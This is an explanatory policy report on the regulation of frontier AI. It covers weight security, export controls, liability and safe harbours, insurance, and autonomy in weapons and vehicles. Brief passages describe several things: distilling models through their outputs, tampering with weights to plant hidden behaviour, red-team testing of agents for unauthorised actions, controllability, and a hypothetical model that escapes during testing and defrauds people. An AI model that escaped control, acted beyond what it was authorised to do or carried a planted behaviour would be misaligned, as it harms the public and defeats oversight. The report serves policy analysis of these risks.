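The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Signatories to the Code of Practice must state which types of attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. This minimum is roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3. The Code is the only one of these official documents that requires developers to specify the attackers. Signatories must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

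A certificate for ordinary good practice probably isn't enough for a signatory to the Code, because the Code defines "state-of-the-art" as something "that goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR 2025, an example framework that combines the Code with SB 53). The Commission judges how far beyond best practice a signatory must go.

### Export controls

Governments have also considered requiring export licences for model weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that required a licence to send unpublished weights to most countries if the model was trained using at least 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

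AsiaOne reported in October 2026, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, that China's commerce ministry had proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad, which normally means sending its weights to a foreign server, but it does not cover foreigners' use of the model through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

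Export control does little to prevent theft, because thieves ignore licensing requirements. Neither the withdrawn American rule nor the Chinese draft would have hindered a hacker. Export control mainly stops a company from openly sending its weights abroad, for example to a data centre in a country with weak security. It can also give prosecutors an additional charge against an employee who steals weights.

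### What leaves without the weights

A rival can use distillation to copy much of a model's ability from its answers, without access to the weights. RAND included distillation among its 38 methods. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the targets were the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that two days after the advisory, Anthropic said it had disrupted such attempts by Chinese firms over the previous eight months.

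Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in November 2026 in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They have a point, since developers everywhere distil their own models and the practice isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the training data.

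Security standards cover distillation badly because the attacker uses a valid account and has permission to read the model's answers. The cap on outgoing data doesn't help much either. A billion tokens of answers take up about 4 gigabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection could transfer in about nine hours, compared with 93 days for the weights. Based on RAND's estimate of running costs, producing those tokens would cost less than $5,000.

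RAND's SL3 includes some measures against distillation, such as detecting and blocking suspicious patterns of questions across many accounts. The SL5 draft suggests removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, which makes the answers less useful for training another model. Both measures make distillation slower and more expensive, but a company that sells answers can't prevent it completely.

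Research methods are even harder to keep secret. A training technique that took years to develop may fit on one page, and an employee can explain it in a conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) therefore proposes a separate set of five security levels for such knowledge and lists 44 ways of stealing it. An attacker might also change the weights instead of copying them, for example to plant a hidden behaviour. *Securing AI Model Weights* does not cover such tampering, and a cap on outgoing data would not prevent it. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST and CAISI write voluntary security standards for frontier developers that cover tampering, with levels based on RAND's.

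Some developers publish their model weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China has embraced open-weight models and that researchers think this is closing the gap with the United States. Once a developer has published a model, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies, and SB 53's duty to protect unreleased weights no longer applies. The EU Code goes further and drops its security commitment for any model less capable than one that people can already download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but it doesn't address concerns about what the downloadable model can do.

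### Where the match holds and where it fails

The five coverage questions show that the older documents have the wrong triggers. A company usually seeks an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate because of a customer's contract, FedRAMP applies when it sells to a federal agency, and Impact Level 6 applies when it handles Secret data. None of these triggers depends on whether a model has become dangerous. The developers' own frameworks do use dangerous capabilities as a trigger, and METR lists weight security among the frameworks' common elements. SB 53 uses compute and revenue, and the AI Act uses compute.

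SB 53 and the EU Code apply to the weights themselves, while a certificate or cloud approval may cover only some of the systems that hold them. Research methods and the model's answers mostly fall outside all of these.

Auditors generally check whether controls are in place and working, not how long a particular attacker would need to get past them. The time needed to copy the weights is one of the few quantities here that an outsider could calculate and verify. A standard could set a minimum, such as a year to copy an eighth of the model, at least for models that a company keeps for its own use.

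Independent bodies check compliance with the older documents. Accredited auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 27001, outside assessors examine services for FedRAMP, and the Defense Department authorises providers at Impact Level 6. RAND's levels have no official examiner, and RAND says they are not a compliance regime. Under the SL5 draft, the developer's own security chief or site manager would approve the secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that provides meaningful assurance.

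A company that fails an audit may lose a certificate or a government contract. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 2 per cent of the estimated cost of training GPT-4. The EU's fines can rise with turnover, so they give a large developer a much stronger reason to spend on security. That holds only if the Commission's small evaluation staff can tell whether the security is adequate.

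## Liability and the standard of care

Fines go to the state, so someone injured by an AI system usually has to sue for compensation. The court then has to decide what the developer should have done. Companies and legislators often hope that a technical standard will settle that question, but how much a standard can settle depends on the kind of claim and on what local law allows it to prove.

### Negligence and product liability

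In most English-speaking countries, the usual liability claim is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant had a duty to be careful, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken (the standard of care), and thereby caused a harm that the law compensates. A technical standard helps show how much care was reasonable. For example, if a wheel comes off a car, whether the mechanic tightened its bolts to the published figure is good evidence of whether he was careful.

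Product liability depends on the product instead of the maker's conduct. An American claimant can argue that a product departed from its design, that the design was unreasonably dangerous, or that the warnings were inadequate. In the first case the maker is liable however careful it was, which lawyers call strict liability. In a dispute about design, many courts ask whether a safer version was feasible at reasonable cost, and a published standard can help show that it was.

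Strict liability for products is partly the work of a private body. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers, included it in a 1964 restatement of the law. Most states adopted it within a few years.

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product, but exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and harmed them, but they don't have to prove carelessness. If they show that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume that it was defective.

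A company that follows a harmonised standard gets the AI Act's presumption of conformity when it deals with regulators, but it gets no presumption under the directive that its product was safe. The directive also covers only individuals who suffer injury, damage to private property or loss of data, so a firm that loses money to AI-assisted ransomware can't claim under it.

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts presume, in some circumstances, that a company's breach of duty caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's rules.

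### Calculating reasonable care

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke away from a pier in New York and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody noticed the leak. Hand held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, and the owner lost a third of its compensation for the sinking.

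Hand reasoned that a precaution is due if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. (The printed opinion gives this correctly in words but has the symbol the wrong way round.)

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on extra testing before it releases a model, and that without the testing there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million, five times the cost of the testing, so a developer that skipped the testing would be negligent.

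This assumes that testing removes the whole risk. Tests only find problems, which the developer then has to fix, so the cost of testing should be compared with the resulting reduction in expected loss. The $2 million is well spent if it leads to changes that reduce the risk by at least a fifth. If the original chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $1 million, and reasonable care would not require the testing. Nobody has the failure data to tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 for a frontier model.

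Judge Learned Hand's negligence formula weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability and severity of the harm it could prevent. He offered it tentatively, and courts seldom calculate with it. A standard is appealing partly because a committee has already judged which precautions are worth the burden.

### When a whole industry is careless

Hand had dealt with careless industries fifteen years earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. A weather station had broadcast a warning of strong winds the evening before. Neither tug received it, because the only radios were the masters' own and weren't working. Four other tows had already taken shelter after a milder forecast that morning.

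Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could argue that it had followed common practice. Judge Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that reasonable care is usually what people in a trade do, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts ultimately decide what care is required. A radio was cheap and reliable, and tugs could not get its warnings any other way.

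Some tugs had radios and others did not, so Hand didn't have to condemn a universal custom. He thought it enough that some owners had seen the need, which makes the decision narrower than people often suggest. Frontier developers are similarly divided. Five of the twelve in METR's comparison made no commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, and a claimant could argue that they resembled the tug owner in Hand's case.

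Hand also considered a federal statute on ships' radios, which required transmitters for calling for help. He found that it had no bearing on whether a tug needed a receiver for weather forecasts. Similarly, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would have little bearing on a case where the developer had failed to test for biological dangers.

American courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors do, which is more deference than they give most defendants. AI developers would benefit from the same treatment, but their field has no comparable training, licensing or settled practice. The better comparison is probably The T.J. Hooper (1932), in which a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for not equipping their tugs with working radios, even though doing so was not yet standard practice in the industry.

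### Four effects a standard can have

Legislators can give a standard more weight than it has in an ordinary negligence case.

| Effect | What happens in court | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The court weighs compliance along with everything else | Ordinary negligence under California's Civil Code | In force |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes the defendant was careful until the claimant produces evidence against it | California's SB 813, as amended in spring 2025 | Legislators removed the provision |
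| Affirmative defence | The defendant avoids liability if it proves that it met set conditions | Texas HB 149 | In force since January 2026 |
| Immunity | The claim fails, however strong the evidence of carelessness | The federal RISE Act | Introduced in June 2025 |

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* shields a company from liability for a violation that it discovers through an internal review, provided it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem, and the defence applies only to those suits. A Texan injured by an AI system would bring an ordinary claim, in which the company could cite the NIST profile only as evidence.

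The act's main prohibitions, such as the ban on building a system to encourage suicide or unlawful discrimination, also depend on intent. A risk management programme has little bearing on whether a company had that intent. The highest penalty for a single violation is $200,000, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that customers sue over a data breach has an affirmative defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as NIST's SP 800-53 or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The law covers personal and similar information, so it would probably not help a developer if someone used stolen model weights to cause harm.

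Colorado's 2024 AI act would have given NIST's framework a larger role. Companies that used AI for decisions such as hiring would have owed consumers reasonable care, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could have demonstrated it with a risk programme consistent with the framework. The state replaced the act before it took effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the duty of care, the risk programme and the affirmative defences among the parts that legislators removed.

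The new Colorado law consists mainly of duties to inform consumers and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

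Two US Senate bills would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from civil suits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used their system. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation about the model, and the protection would not cover recklessness. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective designs and missing warnings.

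### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a party from some liability if it followed a named standard or practice. The original version of California's SB 813 proposed an ambitious safe harbour, under which the state's attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifiers.

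*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, criticised the defence as "near total immunity" because it covered everything except intentional misconduct. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer, and the certifier could at worst lose its licence.

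In April 2025 the senator behind the bill agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption for developers only. A claimant could overcome the presumption with evidence that the court found contrary to it, so it would have mattered most where the claimant had little evidence. By January 2026 the presumption was gone too. An analysis from the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813* (2026), lists no liability provision among the bill's terms and quotes the trade group TechNet's complaint that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

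Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) say that a state agency must act by 1 January 2028 on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations". They do not mention a presumption of care. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill and a companion law on registering auditors, while the Business Software Alliance objected to a separate Californian regime. Virginia has ordered a study of similar organisations, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk.

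A developer that passes such a review in California can still show the result to a jury, which decides how much weight it deserves.

### Arguments over safe harbours

Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal, makes the fullest case for a safe harbour. Developers could choose to have a licensed private body audit them every year. In return, they would not be liable when customers misused their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would remain liable for their own use of a model, for example if it escaped during testing and defrauded people.

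He first argues that a safe harbour would make the law more certain. Without one, judges and juries with no technical expertise would write the earliest rules, in whichever cases happened to reach them. Most cases settle or are dismissed, so they set no precedent. A voluntary scheme also has to give developers a reason to let auditors in, and developers value protection from lawsuits highly.

Ball also compares AI with other technologies that much else depends on, such as the phone network. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. Negligence law covers harms that were reasonably foreseeable, and he argues that almost anything people do with intelligence is foreseeable to a company that sells it. The comparison is weaker than it first appears because a phone company doesn't write the fraudster's script, while a developer that runs its own model can train it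 to refuse and watch for abuse. Ball himself points out that many of the industries protected from such suits are among the most heavily regulated in America.

Opponents worry that developers will do no more than a minimum standard requires. Suppose a certificate requires $1 million of testing, and another $2 million would prevent an expected loss of $10 million. A developer that can be sued has a reason to spend the extra money, but one with immunity saves $2 million by doing only the required testing. The Judiciary Committee's analysts add that companies using a certified system would be better off not looking for faults, since under the original bill they could be liable only for intentional harm.

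Certifiers would also compete for developers' business, and developers may prefer lenient certifiers. Ball answers that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But revoking the licence of a certifier with many clients would be more disruptive, and officials might hesitate to strip several careful companies of protection because of one careless client.

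Immunity based on a management-system certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001 could protect a well-documented company with a dangerous model, because the certificate covers the company's processes rather than the model's safety. A safe harbour that required test results instead would be better, but there are no agreed tests or passing scores for frontier models.

Some of Ball's softer variants avoid the worst of these problems. One would give full protection only for incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in damage, and a rebuttable presumption above it. While standards are this immature, a presumption seems better than immunity because a claimant can still show that the standard was too weak. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed SB 813, thought no special rule was needed, since a company can already argue that it was careful because it met a good standard.

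### What courts have decided about chatbots

In the 2024 Air Canada case, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The tribunal did not need a technical standard to reach that conclusion, because the correct policy was on another page of the airline's website.

The lack of a standard mattered more in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on several grounds. One was that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, whereas OpenAI had evidence that it led the industry in reducing such errors. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, leading the industry would not by itself have proved that OpenAI took reasonable care. But a claimant still has to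 name the missing precaution, as the cargo owners did with the radio, and Walters could have looked for one in a recognised standard if there had been one.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the company behind the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence and product liability claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in its messages. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms.

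That ruling only allowed the claims to proceed, and because of the settlement no jury considered what a careful developer would have done. The lawsuits may still have influenced Character.AI, which stopped allowing under-18s to hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while the cases were pending.

### Insurers as reviewers

An insurer that must pay for a company's accidents has reason to inspect the company first. American fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because electrical fires were costing them money, and it later wrote safety standards such as UL 2849 for e-bikes. Insurers could do something similar for AI by charging careful companies less and refusing to cover reckless ones.

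So far, many insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for certain policies that applies to almost any use of AI. An exclusion doesn't by itself make anyone safer, because the policyholder may keep using AI without cover rather than stop using it.

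Insurers have particular difficulty with losses that happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million loss. Its average payout is $100 million a year, whether or not the losses are independent. If they are independent, the insurer will pay between about $80 million and $120 million in 19 years out of 20. If all 10,000 companies rely on the same model and a single flaw would affect them all, the insurer instead faces a 1 per cent chance each year of paying $10 billion.

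Uncertain law makes this worse. Ball describes how American vaccine and aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and towns struggled to afford or even get liability insurance in the 1980s because nobody could predict what courts would award.

Some insurers are trying certification instead. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers problems such as leaked data, invented answers and unauthorised actions. An outside auditor examines the applicant's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave, repeating the tests every quarter. The certificate can support an insurance policy. This process is closer to a product test than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is. An underwriter that bears some of the losses has a reason to keep the standard strict, although its need for customers may weaken that incentive.

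These policies are meant for ordinary commercial losses, such as those caused by an agent that promises refunds it shouldn't. They are not designed for an epidemic or an attack on a power grid.

### Where liability runs out

A claimant arguing that a frontier developer tested too little has no settled standard to cite. The only sources available are NIST's draft guidance on uplift and developers' frameworks, which differ from one another. Each side can therefore hire its own expert, and a jury has to choose between the two experts.

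Causation may be a bigger obstacle. In the ransomware example used earlier, AI raised the success rate of attacks from 5 to 10 per cent. Of every ten successful attacks with AI, about five would have succeeded without it. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's fault "more likely than not" caused the loss, and 50 per cent is not enough. No victim could meet that test on these figures alone, even though AI caused half the losses. If the success rate rose to 11 per cent, the chance that AI caused a given loss would be about 55 per cent, and every victim could recover in full. Better evidence about a particular attack, such as the attacker's conversations with the model, could change the result, but the developer may be the only one who has it.

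Proof gets harder once somebody has changed the model. The developer of an open-weight model can argue that a criminal removed its safeguards, and courts often treat a third party's crime as breaking the chain of causation unless it was foreseeable. Ball sees the opposite danger, that courts could hold open-weight developers liable however careful they were, by requiring precautions that are possible only when the weights are kept private. The EU's directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control as its manufacturer, but this helps victims only if they can find that person and the person can pay.

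Similar disputes arise even when nothing has been altered. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company argued in part that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Contracts between businesses can also shift responsibility onto a model's users. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* quotes the AI Now Institute's objection that smaller companies downstream lack the resources and access to deal with every risk. Claimants, by contrast, often sue the richest company in the chain. Ball gives the example of Manus, a Chinese start-up's agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and says an American victim would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue.

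A plaintiff with a perfect claim still can't collect more than the defendant can pay. In the earlier example, the developer could spend $2 million on testing to address a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss. If it has only $1 billion, including its insurance, its expected payout is $1 million, half the cost of the testing. The law requires the testing, but the company saves money by skipping it. It would need to have at least $2 billion to lose for the threat of a lawsuit to give it enough financial reason to test.

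The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each reactor operator must buy private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. The act also limits their total liability, so the public or the victims may bear any costs above the limit. A similar fund for frontier AI would have far fewer contributors, and they would be hard to assess without failure data.

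### The coverage questions applied to lawsuits

Liability arises only after harm has happened. A developer that skips an obvious test owes no compensation if no harm results, and the public cannot sue over a theft of model weights that causes no loss. Claimants can sometimes ask a court to stop a dangerous practice before it causes harm, but only if they know about it.

Liability applies more widely than the compute thresholds, with no minimum FLOP or revenue. It can apply to a small model, a hospital that uses one carelessly, or a company that modified someone else's model. A court judges either the defendant's conduct against reasonable care or the product against the safety that people could expect. It does so after the fact and in light of a particular injury, and another court may decide differently.

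The claimant's lawyers and experts do most of the checking, and they can demand internal documents that certifiers may never have seen. They have a strong incentive to find faults, but usually only when the likely award justifies the expense. Insurers and private certifiers can check earlier, but they have less power to compel answers.

A developer that loses a lawsuit pays damages, which can far exceed the penalties under California's SB 53. If it settles on confidential terms instead, other developers learn little about which precaution was missing.

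## Autonomy in weapons, machines and software agents

A system that acts without human approval can do a lot of harm before anybody notices, and lawsuits come only after the harm. Officials who want rules that apply earlier will find many documents about autonomy, but armies, carmakers and software companies use the word differently, so a rule for one may not help with the others.

### What "autonomous" and "controllable" mean

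ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, reserves "autonomous" for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight (ISO/IEC, 2022). An automated system only has to function without human intervention under specified conditions. A driverless taxi that picks its own route is automated, because the passenger chose the destination. It would be autonomous if it could switch to delivering parcels without anyone's permission. The standard also defines an AI agent as an automated entity, so most of what people call autonomous agents would not count as autonomous.

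Few other bodies use the word this way. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, compares several definitions and points out that ISO's contradicts those in which people set the goal in advance. NIST's older framework for unmanned systems, for example, describes a system's ability to sense, plan and act to achieve goals that its operator assigned. The EU's Machinery Regulation calls a mobile machine autonomous if its essential safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement. The glossary entry objects that such a machine would stop being autonomous when a safety function failed, although it would only have become unsafe. In its aviation vocabulary, the British standards body BSI (2024) treats autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control. Mapping these documents to each other because they all contain the word "autonomy" is therefore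 only a syntactic comparison.

Controllability is often closer to what people are worried about. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) describes it as the property that lets a controller intervene in how a system functions. The system must show the controller what state it is in, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A washing machine with a display and a working stop button meets both requirements. A system that can't receive or execute instructions is in an "out of control state", whether the cause is a broken connection, a defect or an attack.

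TS 8200 also covers the transfer of control, which takes time and may leave either side uncertain about who is in charge. The washing machine, for example, keeps its door locked until the water has drained, so its owner can't take the laundry out immediately after pressing stop. ISO/IEC recommends that each state last long enough for people to test it and act on it, which is hard to arrange for software that takes several actions a second.

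The controller in TS 8200 may be a person or "another external agent", which can be a second program, so a company could meet both conditions with no human watching. ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, so a buyer can't assume that a "controllable" system is supervised.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the Protocol to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers ask, for instance, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a specific military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. *Legal review of new weapons*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains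 that some states outside the Protocol, including the United States, also review their weapons.

Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret. The Protocol doesn't set a method or require a permanent committee, although a state that regularly buys weapons needs some consistent procedure. An older ICRC page, *Review of new weapons*, notes that only a few countries are known to have formal review mechanisms.

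Article 36 doesn't mention autonomy, which makes it quite adaptable. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, discusses weapons that select and engage physical targets, but also software that autonomously targets an enemy's computer networks and would be missed by a review limited to drones.

AI makes the legal review of a weapon harder, because the result depends on where and how soldiers use the system. A program that reliably distinguishes tanks from tractors in a desert may fail in a town, so a reviewer might approve it only for use in the desert. Suppliers also update their models after approval. A change that alters a weapon's function generally calls for a new review, but states have not agreed how much retraining counts as such a change. If the army installs updates every month and a review takes six months, each version will be out of use before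 its review is finished.

### The Pentagon's approvals

The United States has a separate policy for autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A commander still sets the mission, so in ISO's vocabulary the weapon is automated rather than autonomous.

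The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every strike, although people often assume it does. A commander can exercise that judgement earlier, when deciding where to send the weapon, for how long, and against what.

A weapon that falls under the special review needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must give the first approval. For the second, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research. The officials consider whether the weapon can keep an engagement within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, whether it will stop or ask for instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that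 users need adequate training and that the controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators". The directive also requires new testing if machine learning changes how the weapon operates, which is stricter than most commercial AI rules.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator selected, don't need the special review. Neither do supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2023, Breaking Defense found an earlier Pentagon statement implying that no programme had ever gone through the review, either because no proposal had met the criteria or because those that did had received waivers. Later statements were more ambiguous, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*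 (2026) still describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive, so outsiders can't tell whether the review body has ever reviewed a programme.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to a passage quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked in a letter what the department would do to limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, and the 2023 version appears to be the latest public one.

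A yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast. But it also lets each administration loosen the rules with little publicity, because the directive is department policy and Congress doesn't vote on it.

### Two more years in Geneva

International rules would be harder for one government to rewrite. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. They are to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed going straight to negotiations.

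The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. The Congressional Research Service points out that the drafters also lack an agreed definition of the weapons they are meant to regulate.

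*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command to unite the Pentagon's drone efforts. The command's target date to begin operating is 1 October 2027, before the Geneva experts' deadline.

### A contract in place of a review

With no treaty and a directive that the Pentagon can change, one supplier, Anthropic, tried to set limits itself by seeking assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026).

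The courts have disagreed about the government's response. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

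The government has a reasonable point that a commander can't rely on a supplier that might restrict its model during an operation, and that voters never chose Anthropic to decide which lawful uses of force are acceptable. But limiting the model to "lawful" use would have left that decision to Article 36-style legal reviews that outsiders don't see and to a directive that the customer writes.

A contract term is a poor replacement for a review. It binds only one supplier's customer, who can buy from a competitor, and the supplier has few ways to check what happens on a classified network. The term also depends on how "autonomous weapon" is defined. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's definitions came up in the dispute. Suppose a language model lists 200 targets and an officer approves them in ten minutes, or three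 seconds each. Because the officer has selected the targets, the missile is only semi-autonomous, and a ban on autonomous weapons in the directive's sense would not apply. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would allow a review to cover the target list.

NSPM-11 also requires the military's AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The phrase doesn't specify who should have control. For the Pentagon, it is presumably the commander, in which case a supplier that keeps some control over a system makes it less controllable.

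### Cars and robots

Engineers have more experience with autonomy on roads. SAE J3016 defines six levels of driving automation. ISO publishes a technically equivalent version as the ISO/SAE document *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021).

| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The driver, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency help |
| 1 | The driver, with help on either steering or speed |
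| 2 | The driver, who must supervise while the system handles both |
| 3 | The system, in limited conditions, but a person must take over when it asks |
| 4 | The system, in limited conditions, and it can bring the car to a safe stop without help |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive |

A level describes the feature in use, not the car, so the same car may be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in a car park. Levels don't measure safety either, since a Level 4 shuttle moving slowly around a campus may be much safer than a Level 2 car at high speed. J3016 sets no safety requirements, and its equivalent for diggers and bulldozers, ISO 7334, only defines terms (ISO, 2025). A rule that an AI agent must be "no higher than Level 3" would use the level numbers without any of the engineering behind them.

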